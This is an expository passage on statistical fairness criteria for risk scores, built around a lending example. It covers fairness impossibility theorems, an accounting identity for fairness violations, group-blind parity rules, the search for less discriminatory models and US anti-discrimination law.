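- balance for the positive class, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups
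- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people who do not have the outcome

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider three fairness criteria for a risk score: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't have it. They prove that a score can satisfy all three only if everyone's outcome can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

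The proof needs only averages. Calibration means that the scores in each band add up to the number of people in it who repay. For example, 600 High applicants with scores of 0.8 have a total score of 480, and 480 of them repay. Adding up the bands, a group's total score equals its number of repayers, so its average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score among the group's repayers and x the average among its defaulters. Then

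p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y).

If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. But p / (1 − p) differs when the base rates differ, so the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1. Every repayer then has a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The lender's scores are calibrated, so with base rates of 62% and 38% they cannot be balanced.

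| Average score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among repayers | 0.713 | 0.532 |
| Among defaulters | 0.468 | 0.287 |

When base rates are equal, a lender can always satisfy the three conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as their score, but this does not help the lender choose between them. More informative scores may still violate the conditions, because one group's scores can be more spread out than the other's.

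Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the result. The smaller the permitted violations of the criteria, the closer the data must come to perfect prediction or equal base rates. In the lending example, suppose the scores are calibrated and repayers have the same average score in both groups. The defaulters' averages can then be within 0.05 of each other only if the repayers' average is at least 0.95.

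Adding demographic parity does not help, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, and the base rates are 0.62 and 0.38. Matsui Smola and Smola show that any two of the three main kinds of outcome-based criterion conflict when base rates differ. No score can have the same distribution in both groups if a given score must also correspond to the same outcome rate in both. Only a score that predicts the outcome perfectly can meet that second requirement and have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. The third pair requires the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, which is what made the scrubbed features useless.

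### What the theorems show about treatment

Every criterion in these theorems is a population statistic, so the theorems by themselves show a conflict among outcome-based criteria, not between equal treatment and equal outcomes.

Calibrated scores can still treat people differently solely because of their group, even though calibration ensures that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone who has it. If the lender gave everyone in group 1 a score of 0.62 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.38, the scores would be calibrated within groups but would depend only on group membership. Unawareness does not avoid the impossibility result, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof applies whether or not the score uses the protected attribute.

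The theorems establish a conflict between treatment and outcome only if we add the premise that equal treatment means giving people with equal evidence the same score and then applying one cut-off. In the lending example, accurate scores that treat people equally in this sense are calibrated within groups, because group membership adds no information about repayment once the band is known. The theorem therefore implies that the scores are unbalanced, and the cut-off of two-thirds gives the two groups true positive rates of 77.4% and 42.1%.

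Both parts of the premise are necessary. Suppose the lender learns whom the equalized-odds rule would approve, including the results of its lotteries, and then assigns new scores.

| New score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the equalized-odds rule approves | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Applicants the equalized-odds rule refuses | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These scores are calibrated within each group, up to rounding. A single cut-off of 0.5 approves exactly the same people as the equalized-odds rule, so the error rates are also equal. But a Medium applicant gets 0.4 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, although both have a 50% chance of repaying. The unequal treatment is now in the score instead of the cut-off. This is consistent with both theorems because repayers' average scores and the predictive values still differ between the groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites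 work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) on when calibrated scores and a single cut-off can produce equal error rates.

The premise is less clearly a good account of equal treatment, partly because people can disagree about what counts as evidence. In the earlier variant of the example, Medium applicants' repayment rates differed between the groups, so the lender could have group-blind scores or scores calibrated within groups, but not both. People who agree that equal evidence deserves an equal score can still disagree about whether these applicants should have the same score.

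The single cut-off needs a separate justification. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score is not calibrated within groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Calibration removes that incentive, but there may be other reasons to use different cut-offs. For example, if people in group 2 have fewer other lenders to turn to, a wrongful refusal harms them more, and a lender who gives equal weight to everyone's interests might use a lower cut-off for them.

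The premise also takes the available evidence as given. A lender that collects rent records for only one group can treat equal files equally and still make it harder for good borrowers in the other group to show that they would repay. The premise is most convincing when the evidence is equally good for both groups and mistakes harm them equally. Under those conditions, the theorems do show that equal treatment conflicts with equal average scores among people who would repay.

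### Whether fairness requires these statistics

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness in the first place. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and who are sitting in two rooms. Suppose each room holds 1,000 people and the coins have these chances of landing heads:

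| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 600 at 75%, 400 at 12.5% | 500 at 60%, 500 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor uses the chance printed on each coin as the score and predicts heads when that chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and they don't depend on the room, so it is hard to see how they are unfair to the people in either room. Yet the selection rates, error rates and predictive values all differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

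Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People Are Not Coins*, reply that the coin case differs from most predictions about people. The number printed on a coin describes that coin alone, while a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from other people's records. They argue that a statistical criterion might be necessary for fair predictions based on groups of people even if it is not for the coins. This weakens Hedden's generalisation, but the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why using other people's records makes a particular criterion, such as equal false positive rates, necessary.

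Another answer is that the rooms are arbitrary, whereas race and sex have a history. If one group has long been disproportionately subject to wrongful detention, a higher false positive rate for that group adds to the burden even if the predictor is accurate. Hedden can accept that the burden matters and attribute the injustice to that history, or to what courts do with the predictions. This distinction may matter little to a legislator deciding whether to use the tool, but it affects whether changing the predictions is the right remedy.

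Violating a criterion can also be good evidence of unfairness even if fairness does not require meeting it. Deborah Hellman defends such a view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act, so she gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is 805 to 532 (about 1.5) for Black defendants and 349 to 461 (about 0.76) for white defendants. This difference gives reason to suspect that the tool balances wrongful detention against wrongful release differently for the two groups, though Hellman does not claim that the difference is itself unfair.

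The suspicion can be unfounded. The ratios in the coin example are 3 and 1, although the predictor uses the same cut-off in both rooms. The lender's one-cut-off rule has ratios of 0.86 in group 1 and 0.18 in group 2, although it also applies the same balance of risks to every applicant. Hellman's weaker claim still holds in such cases, because she uses the ratio as a reason to investigate.

### Approximate satisfaction

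The theorems rule out exact equality, but nobody running a court or a bank expects two rates to match exactly. How large the remaining gaps must be follows from Chouldechova's identity. If two groups have the same error rates, then

PPV₁ / (1 − PPV₁) ÷ PPV₂ / (1 − PPV₂) = p₁ / (1 − p₁) ÷ p₂ / (1 − p₂).

The right-hand side is 2.66 in the lending example, and changing the prediction rule cannot alter it. Under the equalized-odds rule, the predictive values are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. But better predictions bring both values closer to 100%, where the same ratio corresponds to a smaller gap. If the true positive rate were 20 times the false positive rate, the predictive values would be 97.0% and 92.5%.

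According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026), *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, and that this becomes easier as models improve. This is compatible with the approximate theorem, which describes what happens as the violations shrink towards zero but does not determine what is possible with a tolerance of several points.

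A weaker predictor, such as COMPAS, may need a wider tolerance for differences in predictive value. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, the tool's predictive value would be about 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for white defendants. A court that accepted this 11-point gap could have equal error rates, provided a tool could achieve them. Chouldechova likewise finds that allowing even small differences in predictive value leaves a wide choice of error rates. Someone still has to decide whether 11 points is small, since the gap affects how much a judge should trust a higher-risk label.

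### An accounting identity for the violations

Elzayn and Goldin calculate how far the criteria must fail in total. They need the score to be calibrated only in the whole population, not in each group. Their identity adds up two kinds of violation:

- Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.
- Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score.

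Each gap gets a weight of w × q × (1 − q), where w is the share of the population it covers and q is group 1's share of those people. A gap therefore counts most when it covers many people and both groups are well represented among them. The identity is

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group 1's share of repayers − group 1's share of defaulters).

The lender's scores have a mean squared error of 0.178, which is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. Group 1 makes up 62% of repayers and 38% of defaulters, so the violations must add up to 0.178 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.0427. The scores are calibrated within groups, so this total consists entirely of imbalance. The two groups' average scores differ by 0.181 among repayers and by the same amount among defaulters, and each difference contributes 0.181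 × 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.0214.

The proof splits covariances. Code group membership A as 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. The covariance of two quantities equals their average covariance within categories plus the covariance of the category averages. Splitting Cov(Y, A) by score gives

Cov(Y, A) = miscalibration + Cov(S, A).

Let d be the difference between the average scores of all repayers and all defaulters. Splitting Cov(S, A) by outcome gives

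Cov(S, A) = imbalance + d × Cov(Y, A).

Together these imply that the violations add up to (1 − d) × Cov(Y, A). The covariance equals Var(Y) times the difference between group 1's share of repayers and its share of defaulters. For a calibrated score, (1 − d) × Var(Y) is the mean squared error. In the lending example, d is 0.288 and Var(Y) is 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.712 × 0.25 = 0.178.

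Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows immediately. If there are no violations, either the mean squared error is zero or the two groups have the same base rate.

Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to decisions by giving everyone with the same decision a score equal to their overall repayment rate. Applied to the rules for the lending example, it gives these results:

| | Original scores | One cut-off | Equalized odds | Demographic parity, 400 loans each |
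|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.216 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Imbalance | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Total | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.052 |

Equalized odds removes the imbalance but increases miscalibration by more, because the decisions become less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern on the COMPAS data, where standard fairness methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another and often increased the total. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for yes-or-no outcomes, since only better predictions can reduce the total violation.

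This conclusion holds for the sum of the violations but not necessarily for each one. Under demographic parity, the imbalance now favours group 2, so it is negative and partly cancels the miscalibration. The total of 0.052 therefore understates the separate gaps. A more accurate model could also reduce the total while increasing the violation that matters most in a given setting. As Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge, the identity does not determine which violations are morally acceptable.

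The conflict can disappear when the outcome is not binary. Elzayn and Goldin give an example that fits a lender predicting what fraction of a loan each borrower will repay. Suppose the fractions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the rest. Group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and group membership is unrelated to repayment within each half.

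People with the same prediction then repay the same average fraction in both groups, and people who repay the same fraction get the same prediction. Calibration and balance therefore both hold, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups repay 70% and 30% on average. The example depends on the jump in predictions from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility holds again if predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do, on average, and group 1's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome.

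### Any finite list of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can together guarantee fairness while the groups' data differ, even if their base rates are equal. They treat a criterion as a comparison of averages, in which an auditor chooses some function of a person's features, averages it in each group, and checks that the two averages match. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the lender approves and 0 for everyone else.

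A list of tests can miss a difference between groups. Suppose one group is half High applicants and half Low applicants, and another is all Medium applicants. Both have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%, so they pass a test of equal average scores. But the one-cut-off rule approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. With three bands, adding a test of equal selection rates would detect any difference, because two numbers determine how a group is spread across three bands. With more bands, the auditor needs more tests, and if features can take infinitely many values, a finite list always leaves some possible difference undetected.

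The proof also identifies a test that fails, which uses the function that best separates the two groups, within a limit on how sharply it can vary. If the groups differ at all, the function's average differs between them. The same result holds for the corresponding data if the features are replaced with others, such as error rates or calibration.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that the largest difference a well-chosen list of tests can miss shrinks as the list grows, and shrinks quickly if most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions. They also allow for tests that hold only approximately. If 25 suitably scaled tests each hold to within 0.01, they can account for a total difference of at most 0.05, because this limit grows with the square root of the number of tests.

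A difference between groups is not always unfair, so the theorem is less damaging than it may first appear. A failed test might show only that members of one group tend to use a different phone company, which need not affect anyone's loan. Someone who thinks fairness means equal error rates can accept the theorem and still say that a short list of tests is enough. But the theorem is a reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof that no unfair difference remains.

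### When people respond to the rule

All these results assume that base rates are fixed. But a lending rule can change base rates by making it more or less worthwhile to become a reliable borrower. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that equal error rates and equal predictive values are compatible when people respond to the rule in this way, because an institution can induce the groups to have the same base rate.

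In this method, the institution first equalises the error rates, using lotteries where necessary. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to a decision until people in both groups behave alike. As a result, the groups have the same base rate and error rates, so their predictive values also match.

In a simplified version of the lending example, the equalized-odds rule gives a repayer a 71% chance of approval and a defaulter 29%, so becoming a repayer raises a person's chance by 42 percentage points. If a loan is worth 147 units to an applicant, this gain is worth about 62 units. Suppose the effort needed to become a reliable borrower, measured in the same units, varies evenly from 0 to 100 in group 1 and from 0 to 163 in group 2, perhaps because jobs are harder to find there. People make the effort when it is less than the gain, so 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 2 become repayers.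 To raise group 2's share to 62%, the lender would have to make a loan worth about 240 units to its members, for example by charging them less interest. The drawback is that two approved applicants would then get different terms because they belong to different groups.

Changing the stakes is not always objectionable. The paper cites income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits, which already attach different consequences to the same decision. If people respond only by changing how their files look, without becoming more likely to repay, the base rates stay different and the original conflict remains. The paper also considers two further requirements, equal stakes and aligned incentives, and finds that all four can hold together in a broad range of circumstances but not in general. Where they cannot, an institution that wants both equal error rates and equal predictive values may have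 to give the same decision different consequences in different groups.

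## Equal outcomes from a model that cannot see the group

In the lending example, the rules that achieved demographic parity and equalized odds all needed to know each applicant's group, which violates fairness through unawareness. A lender might therefore look for a rule that satisfies both kinds of criterion by approving equal shares of both groups without taking the protected attribute A as an input. A lottery does this, as does refusing everyone, but a lender that knows only the score band can do little better. To choose more carefully, it needs a proxy for A, such as neighbourhood.

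Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the term "disparate learning processes" for training methods that rely on such proxies. These methods use A to train the model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. They are attractive partly for legal reasons, though whether they are lawful is disputed.

### Using the group only in training

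A common version adds a penalty to the training objective, so that the program minimises

prediction error + λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 2)².

The program needs A to calculate the two averages, but the finished model takes only the permitted features X as input. Other versions set a hard limit on the gap or change the training labels. To change the labels, they turn some of the disadvantaged group's refusals into approvals and some of the other group's approvals into refusals.

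The penalty changes which features are useful. In the lending example, neighbourhood is unrelated to repayment, so a model trained only to predict repayment gives it no weight. Once the penalty applies, adding points for living in the South raises group 2's average score much more than group 1's. The optimiser then gives neighbourhood a weight solely because it indicates group membership.

### Why separate cut-offs are more accurate

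A lender that may use A openly has a simpler method. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the best rule with equal selection rates ranks people within each group by their chance of having the outcome, then applies a separate cut-off to each group. If the lender has decided to make 371 loans in each group, it does best by approving the 371 people in each who are most likely to repay. The two cut-offs will differ unless the same cut-off happens to select 371 people from each group.

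The theorem also covers equal false positive rates. If a court detains some low-risk defendants and releases some high-risk ones from the same group, it can release low-risk defendants and detain high-risk ones instead, so that the number wrongly detained stays the same and the number correctly detained rises. The proof assumes that scores vary continuously. With only three bands, the lender may also need a lottery within the band where the cut-off falls.

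Lipton and colleagues extend the result to approximate parity, where the rule must keep the gap in selection rates below some limit. Starting from the most accurate rule, the lender can approve the refused applicants in group 2 who are most likely to repay, or refuse the approved applicants in group 1 who are least likely to. Each change narrows the gap with the smallest available loss of accuracy. A group-blind rule with the same two selection rates is less accurate than the resulting rule unless it chooses the same people.

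Even the most accurate way to reach parity involves a trade-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and supposed that courts would detain 30% of them. With a single cut-off, courts would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Separate cut-offs could equalise these rates, but 17% of those detained would be people who would have been released under the single cut-off. Violent crime by released defendants, as measured by new arrests, would rise by an estimated 9%.

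### Full and partial information about the group

If the permitted features X completely determine the group A, withholding A makes no difference. There is then a function g with A = g(X), so any rule f(X, A) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which uses only X. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore reproduce separate cut-offs exactly. It can also reproduce a rule that disadvantages group 2, if its developer wants that.

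Features usually reveal the group only partly. Suppose again that 90% of group 1 live in the North and 90% of group 2 in the South. The lender starts from the one-cut-off rule and moves loans from High applicants in the North to Medium applicants in the South. Each move lowers expected repayments by 0.3, as it did when the lender could see the group, but it narrows the gap in selection rates by only 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.2, because some of the applicants who lose loans are in group 2 and some who gain them are in group 1.

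The lender reaches parity by approving every High and Medium applicant in the South and 7 in 13 High applicants in the North, chosen at random. It makes about 371 loans in each group, a selection rate of 37.1%. The total is about 58 loans lower than before, because the lender runs out of Medium applicants in the South before the gap closes, and then refuses some High applicants in the North without replacing them. No other group-blind rule with these selection rates would produce more repayments.

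| | Blind rule | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, High applicants approved | 351 of 600 | 371 of 600 |
| Group 1, Medium applicants approved | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Group 2, High applicants approved | 191 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Group 2, Medium applicants approved | 180 of 200 | 171 of 200 |
| Repaid loans | 533 | 542 |

The loss of nine repayments is small, but the blind rule also changes who gets a loan within each group. It refuses about nine High applicants in group 2 because they live in the North, while approving all 180 of the group's Medium applicants in the South. Those nine would have received loans under the original one-cut-off rule, so a policy meant to help their group makes them worse off. In this example, they would still receive loans under separate cut-offs.

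The blind rule satisfies both unawareness and demographic parity, but it violates individual fairness under any distance based on the chance of repaying. High applicants in the North and South are equally likely to repay, but their chance of approval is 54% in the North and 100% in the South.

The lender could recover some of the lost repayments by adding more proxies, such as the applicant's phone company. Lipton and colleagues point out that disparate learning processes give lenders a reason to do this, because a feature that predicts the group but not the outcome can improve the model's results under the parity requirement. A lender without that requirement would have no reason to collect such a feature.

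### The cut-off moves with the estimated group

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this pattern is general. For two groups of equal size, the best blind rule that satisfies parity approves a person with features x when their estimated chance of repaying is at least

t + k × (P(group 1 | x) − P(group 2 | x)),

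where t is a base cut-off and k is just large enough to equalise the selection rates. In the lending example, t = 0.57 and k = 0.25 give the rule above. A High applicant in the North is very likely to belong to group 1 and faces a cut-off of 0.80, which equals their chance of repaying, so a lottery decides. A Medium applicant in the South faces a cut-off of 0.37. The lender never records anyone's group, but its cut-off depends on an estimate of it.

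Divol and Gaucher also show when the rule disturbs the ranking within groups. If the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, the correction might only add approvals or only remove them. If it does both, some people will lose a loan while a less qualified member of their own group gains one. Divol and Gaucher construct other cases in which a generous lender would refuse someone whom a stricter lender would approve, because the correction for parity changes with the cut-off.

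The theorem describes the best possible blind rule, and a real training method may fall short of it.

### Hair length, admissions and five public datasets

Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring to demonstrate the problem. They generated 2,000 applicants, half of them women. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates between men and women without taking sex as an input. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues (2017) that limits the correlation between the protected attribute and the prediction.

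The model raised women's hiring rate from 26% to 105% of men's by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience. Accuracy at predicting past hiring decisions fell from 96% to 74%. Favouring long hair caused only part of that loss. The simulation's formulas imply that even separate experience cut-offs for men and women would have reduced accuracy to roughly 80%, because past hiring rates were so unequal.

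An employer would not knowingly give a hiring program data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections, then used half of the records to train models with and without Zafar's constraint.

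On the other half, the constraint caused the model to reject 43 applicants it would otherwise have admitted. Most were men, as intended, but five were women whose features, such as country of origin or field of interest, were more typical of male applicants. Many of the applicants who benefited were men whose features were more typical of female applicants. The constraint's effect on each person depended on how closely their features matched those typical of men or women.

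The constraint also achieved little. Sex was hard to infer from these files, with an AUC of 0.59. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a further loss of at most one percentage point in accuracy.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets, setting the separate cut-offs to match the blind method's accuracy. The figures below are the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of everyone else's.

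| Prediction | Protected group | No constraint | Blind method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Women | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing | Married people | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | Women | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | Married people | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure | Married people | 49% | 84% | 100% |

In two of the five cases the blind method moved the rates further apart, and on credit-card default it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. These failures may be specific to Zafar's method, which controls a correlation as a proxy for the selection rates. Lipton and colleagues tested no other disparate learning process, and they say that outperforming Zafar's was not their aim. Their theorem applies to every such method, but the disadvantage shown in the table might be much smaller with a better one. The theorem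 also assumes that the lender knows each person's true chance of the outcome, which is hard to estimate for groups with little data.

### Whether neural networks work out the group

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues tested whether larger models behave in the same way. They trained neural networks on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive". In each experiment, the network predicted one attribute while a penalty pushed it towards equal selection rates between faces with and without another. They used 72 such pairs of attributes and trained networks at 12 penalty strengths for each.

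They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict attractiveness with equal rates for men and women, the classifier's accuracy at identifying sex rose from about 90% to 98%. Unlike the scrubbing methods discussed earlier, a parity penalty does not push the network to remove this information, and apparently favors keeping it.

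Information in a layer need not affect the decision, so the researchers built a second model that used sex openly. It had two outputs, or heads. One head, f, scored attractiveness, and the other, g, estimated sex as a number close to 0 or 1. The model gave a positive answer when

f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂ > 0.

Since g is close to 0 for one sex and 1 for the other, this amounts to a separate cut-off on f for each sex. Merging the two heads into one gives a network of the same form as the original.

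With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this model reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a copy of that network retrained from a different random start did. Conversely, subtracting g from the penalised network's output recovered the decisions of a network trained without any penalty.

Replacing each person's value of g with one typical of the other sex tested how much sex mattered. For the networks closest to parity, this swap changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7%. For networks trained on altered labels, the swap changed up to 35%. In smile detection, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from about 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

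Lohaus and colleagues made the replacement in the two-headed model, so the 30% is an estimate of what the penalised network was doing. It supports a claim about the network's overall behaviour, but they accept that it can't show that a particular person got a different decision because of their sex, since retrained networks also disagree about individuals. They conclude only that some methods treat people differently by group on some datasets.

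Sex is also unusually easy to infer from photographs. The networks had nearly complete information about it, so they could come close to applying a separate cut-off to each sex. The admissions files contained much less of this information, and the model reordered people within each sex. Requiring equal outcomes from a model that cannot see the group can therefore produce both hidden group detection and arbitrary sorting, with detection dominating when the proxies are good and sorting when they are poor.

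### Reasons to keep the rule blind

Some lenders have to use a model that does not take the group as an input. Divol and Gaucher note that the law may forbid using the attribute, or the attribute may be unavailable when the decision is made. For example, a lender might know the groups of past borrowers who took part in a survey but not the groups of new applicants.

Unlike separate cut-offs, a blind rule also treats applicants with identical files the same way. In the lending example, 20 Medium applicants from group 1 live in the South, and the blind rule approves them all. Separate cut-offs would refuse them while approving most of their neighbours in group 2 whose files are identical. The refused applicants could reasonably object, even if separate cut-offs produced nine more repayments. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that openly favouring a disadvantaged group may correct for past discrimination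 in some settings and count as discrimination in others. They mention Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there.

The proxy may even be a better guide than group membership to who deserves help. Suppose banks had avoided the South for decades, so that people there have thin credit records whichever group they belong to. Extra points for living in the South would then go to people who had suffered the disadvantage, and the High applicants in group 2 who live in the North would have a weaker claim to them. Hair length can't be defended this way, but a disparate learning process doesn't distinguish between the two, because it weights a feature by how well it predicts the group and how little using it reduces accuracy.

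The argument from distrust supported a complete ban on using A, but it gives less support to these methods. A developer who has A during training can steer loans away from a group as easily as towards it, and this is harder to detect than a difference between two published cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues add that policymakers can debate whether a cut-off should be 0.5 or 0.6 more easily than they can debate the value of λ. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues for scrutinising the human choices behind an algorithm, such as the outcome it predicts and the data it learns from, and then allowing it to use personal attributes more freely. It also says that giving the algorithm access to race is sometimes the best remedy for biased data.

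### Searching among equally accurate models

A milder approach keeps the training objective unchanged. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions, which is called model multiplicity. They can train each one without A, use A only to measure each group's selection rate, and keep the model with the smallest gap between groups. The chosen model is a less discriminatory algorithm if it has a smaller disparity than the original and serves the lender's purposes equally well.

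In the lending example, suppose the lender has money for 900 loans, enough for all 800 High applicants and 100 of the 400 Medium ones. One model chooses Medium applicants from the North and another chooses them from the South. The lender expects 690 repayments with either model. The first approves 69% of group 1 and 21% of group 2, and the second approves 61% and 29%. Choosing the second model narrows the gap in approval rates from 48 percentage points to 32 without reducing expected repayments or denying any High applicant a loan.

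*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate effect, a less discriminatory alternative will almost always exist. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine the limits of this search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A perfectly accurate model cannot select groups at equal rates when their base rates differ, but they show that below a certain level of performance, some rule always does at least as well with no disparity.

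In the lending example, where a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, this ceiling corresponds to a profit of 760 units, while the one-cut-off rule earns only 320. A rule with equal selection rates could therefore earn 320 in principle, but it would have to identify repayers within each band. With the information it has, the lender can earn at most 160 under parity. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may be unable to achieve what the ceiling allows.

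Computation is a smaller obstacle, because a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find a rule close to the least discriminatory one. Deciding whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but this matters only if tiny improvements count. The proof relates this decision to the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up exactly to a target.

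A more serious difficulty is knowing whether an improvement is real. Someone who already has the data can write a rule that just lists whom to approve. The rule can be perfectly accurate on one set of applicants and have no disparity on another, yet be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how one can reasonably expect it to perform in future, which requires judgement about matters such as the model's complexity.

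They tested a simple search on two public datasets. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by varying the training sample or the random starting point. They then sampled up to 100 versions at a time, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records, and measured its disparity on another. On the Adult income data, the chosen decision tree's gap in selection rates was 4.5 points smaller than average. The reduction was 1.7 points for logistic regression and 1 point or less for random forests. The random forests' predictions also became slightly more useful, while those of logistic regression became less useful. On the smaller German Credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant.

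The search often failed to choose the trained model with the smallest disparity on new records. Among random forests on the Adult data, it chose that model only 30% to 37% of the time. On German Credit, it did so in less than 2% of searches. A firm that rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory may therefore have searched in good faith.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses how long a firm should keep training models in search of a less discriminatory one. The firm should stop when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The firm doesn't know the expected improvement, so the paper's method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The limit holds with a probability the firm chooses, such as 95%, and the firm could show it to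 a court. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the method usually trained tens more models than a firm with perfect information would have.

Selection rate gaps in those tests often varied by about 20 percentage points across thousands of models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The expected gap shrank most over the first models trained. After about 60, each additional model reduced it by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 records, but a credit company may have millions. They expect models trained on that much data to differ less from one another, so a real lender might gain less from retraining, and each attempt might cost more.

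## What anti-discrimination law asks of each kind of criterion

Disparate treatment and disparate impact, the two theories of discrimination in United States law, loosely resemble treatment-based and outcome-based criteria, and researchers often borrow the legal names for technical conditions. But both legal tests depend on facts that a fairness criterion leaves out, such as why an employer chose a rule and whether the rule serves the employer's business. Whether a model satisfies a criterion therefore does not determine whether it is lawful.

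### Disparate treatment and the reason for a decision

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether an employer has committed disparate treatment therefore depends on why it acted. Some employers' policies refer openly to the protected attribute A. When an employer hides its reason, the person suing must prove it from circumstances such as managers' remarks, departures from normal procedure, or statistics the employer can't explain.

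Fairness through unawareness rules out only the explicit use of the protected attribute A. A bank manager who sets a strict cut-off to reduce group 2's share of loans is discriminating intentionally, even though the rule does not use group membership. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids intentional discrimination in lending, which Title VII does not cover.

Open use of A in employment is usually unlawful, even if the employer means no harm and its statistics are correct. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that difference but still found discrimination, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. An employer who used A to make its scores more accurate would face the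 same objection. In 1991 Congress also banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. This rules out separate cut-offs in hiring, although they are the most accurate way to equalise selection rates.

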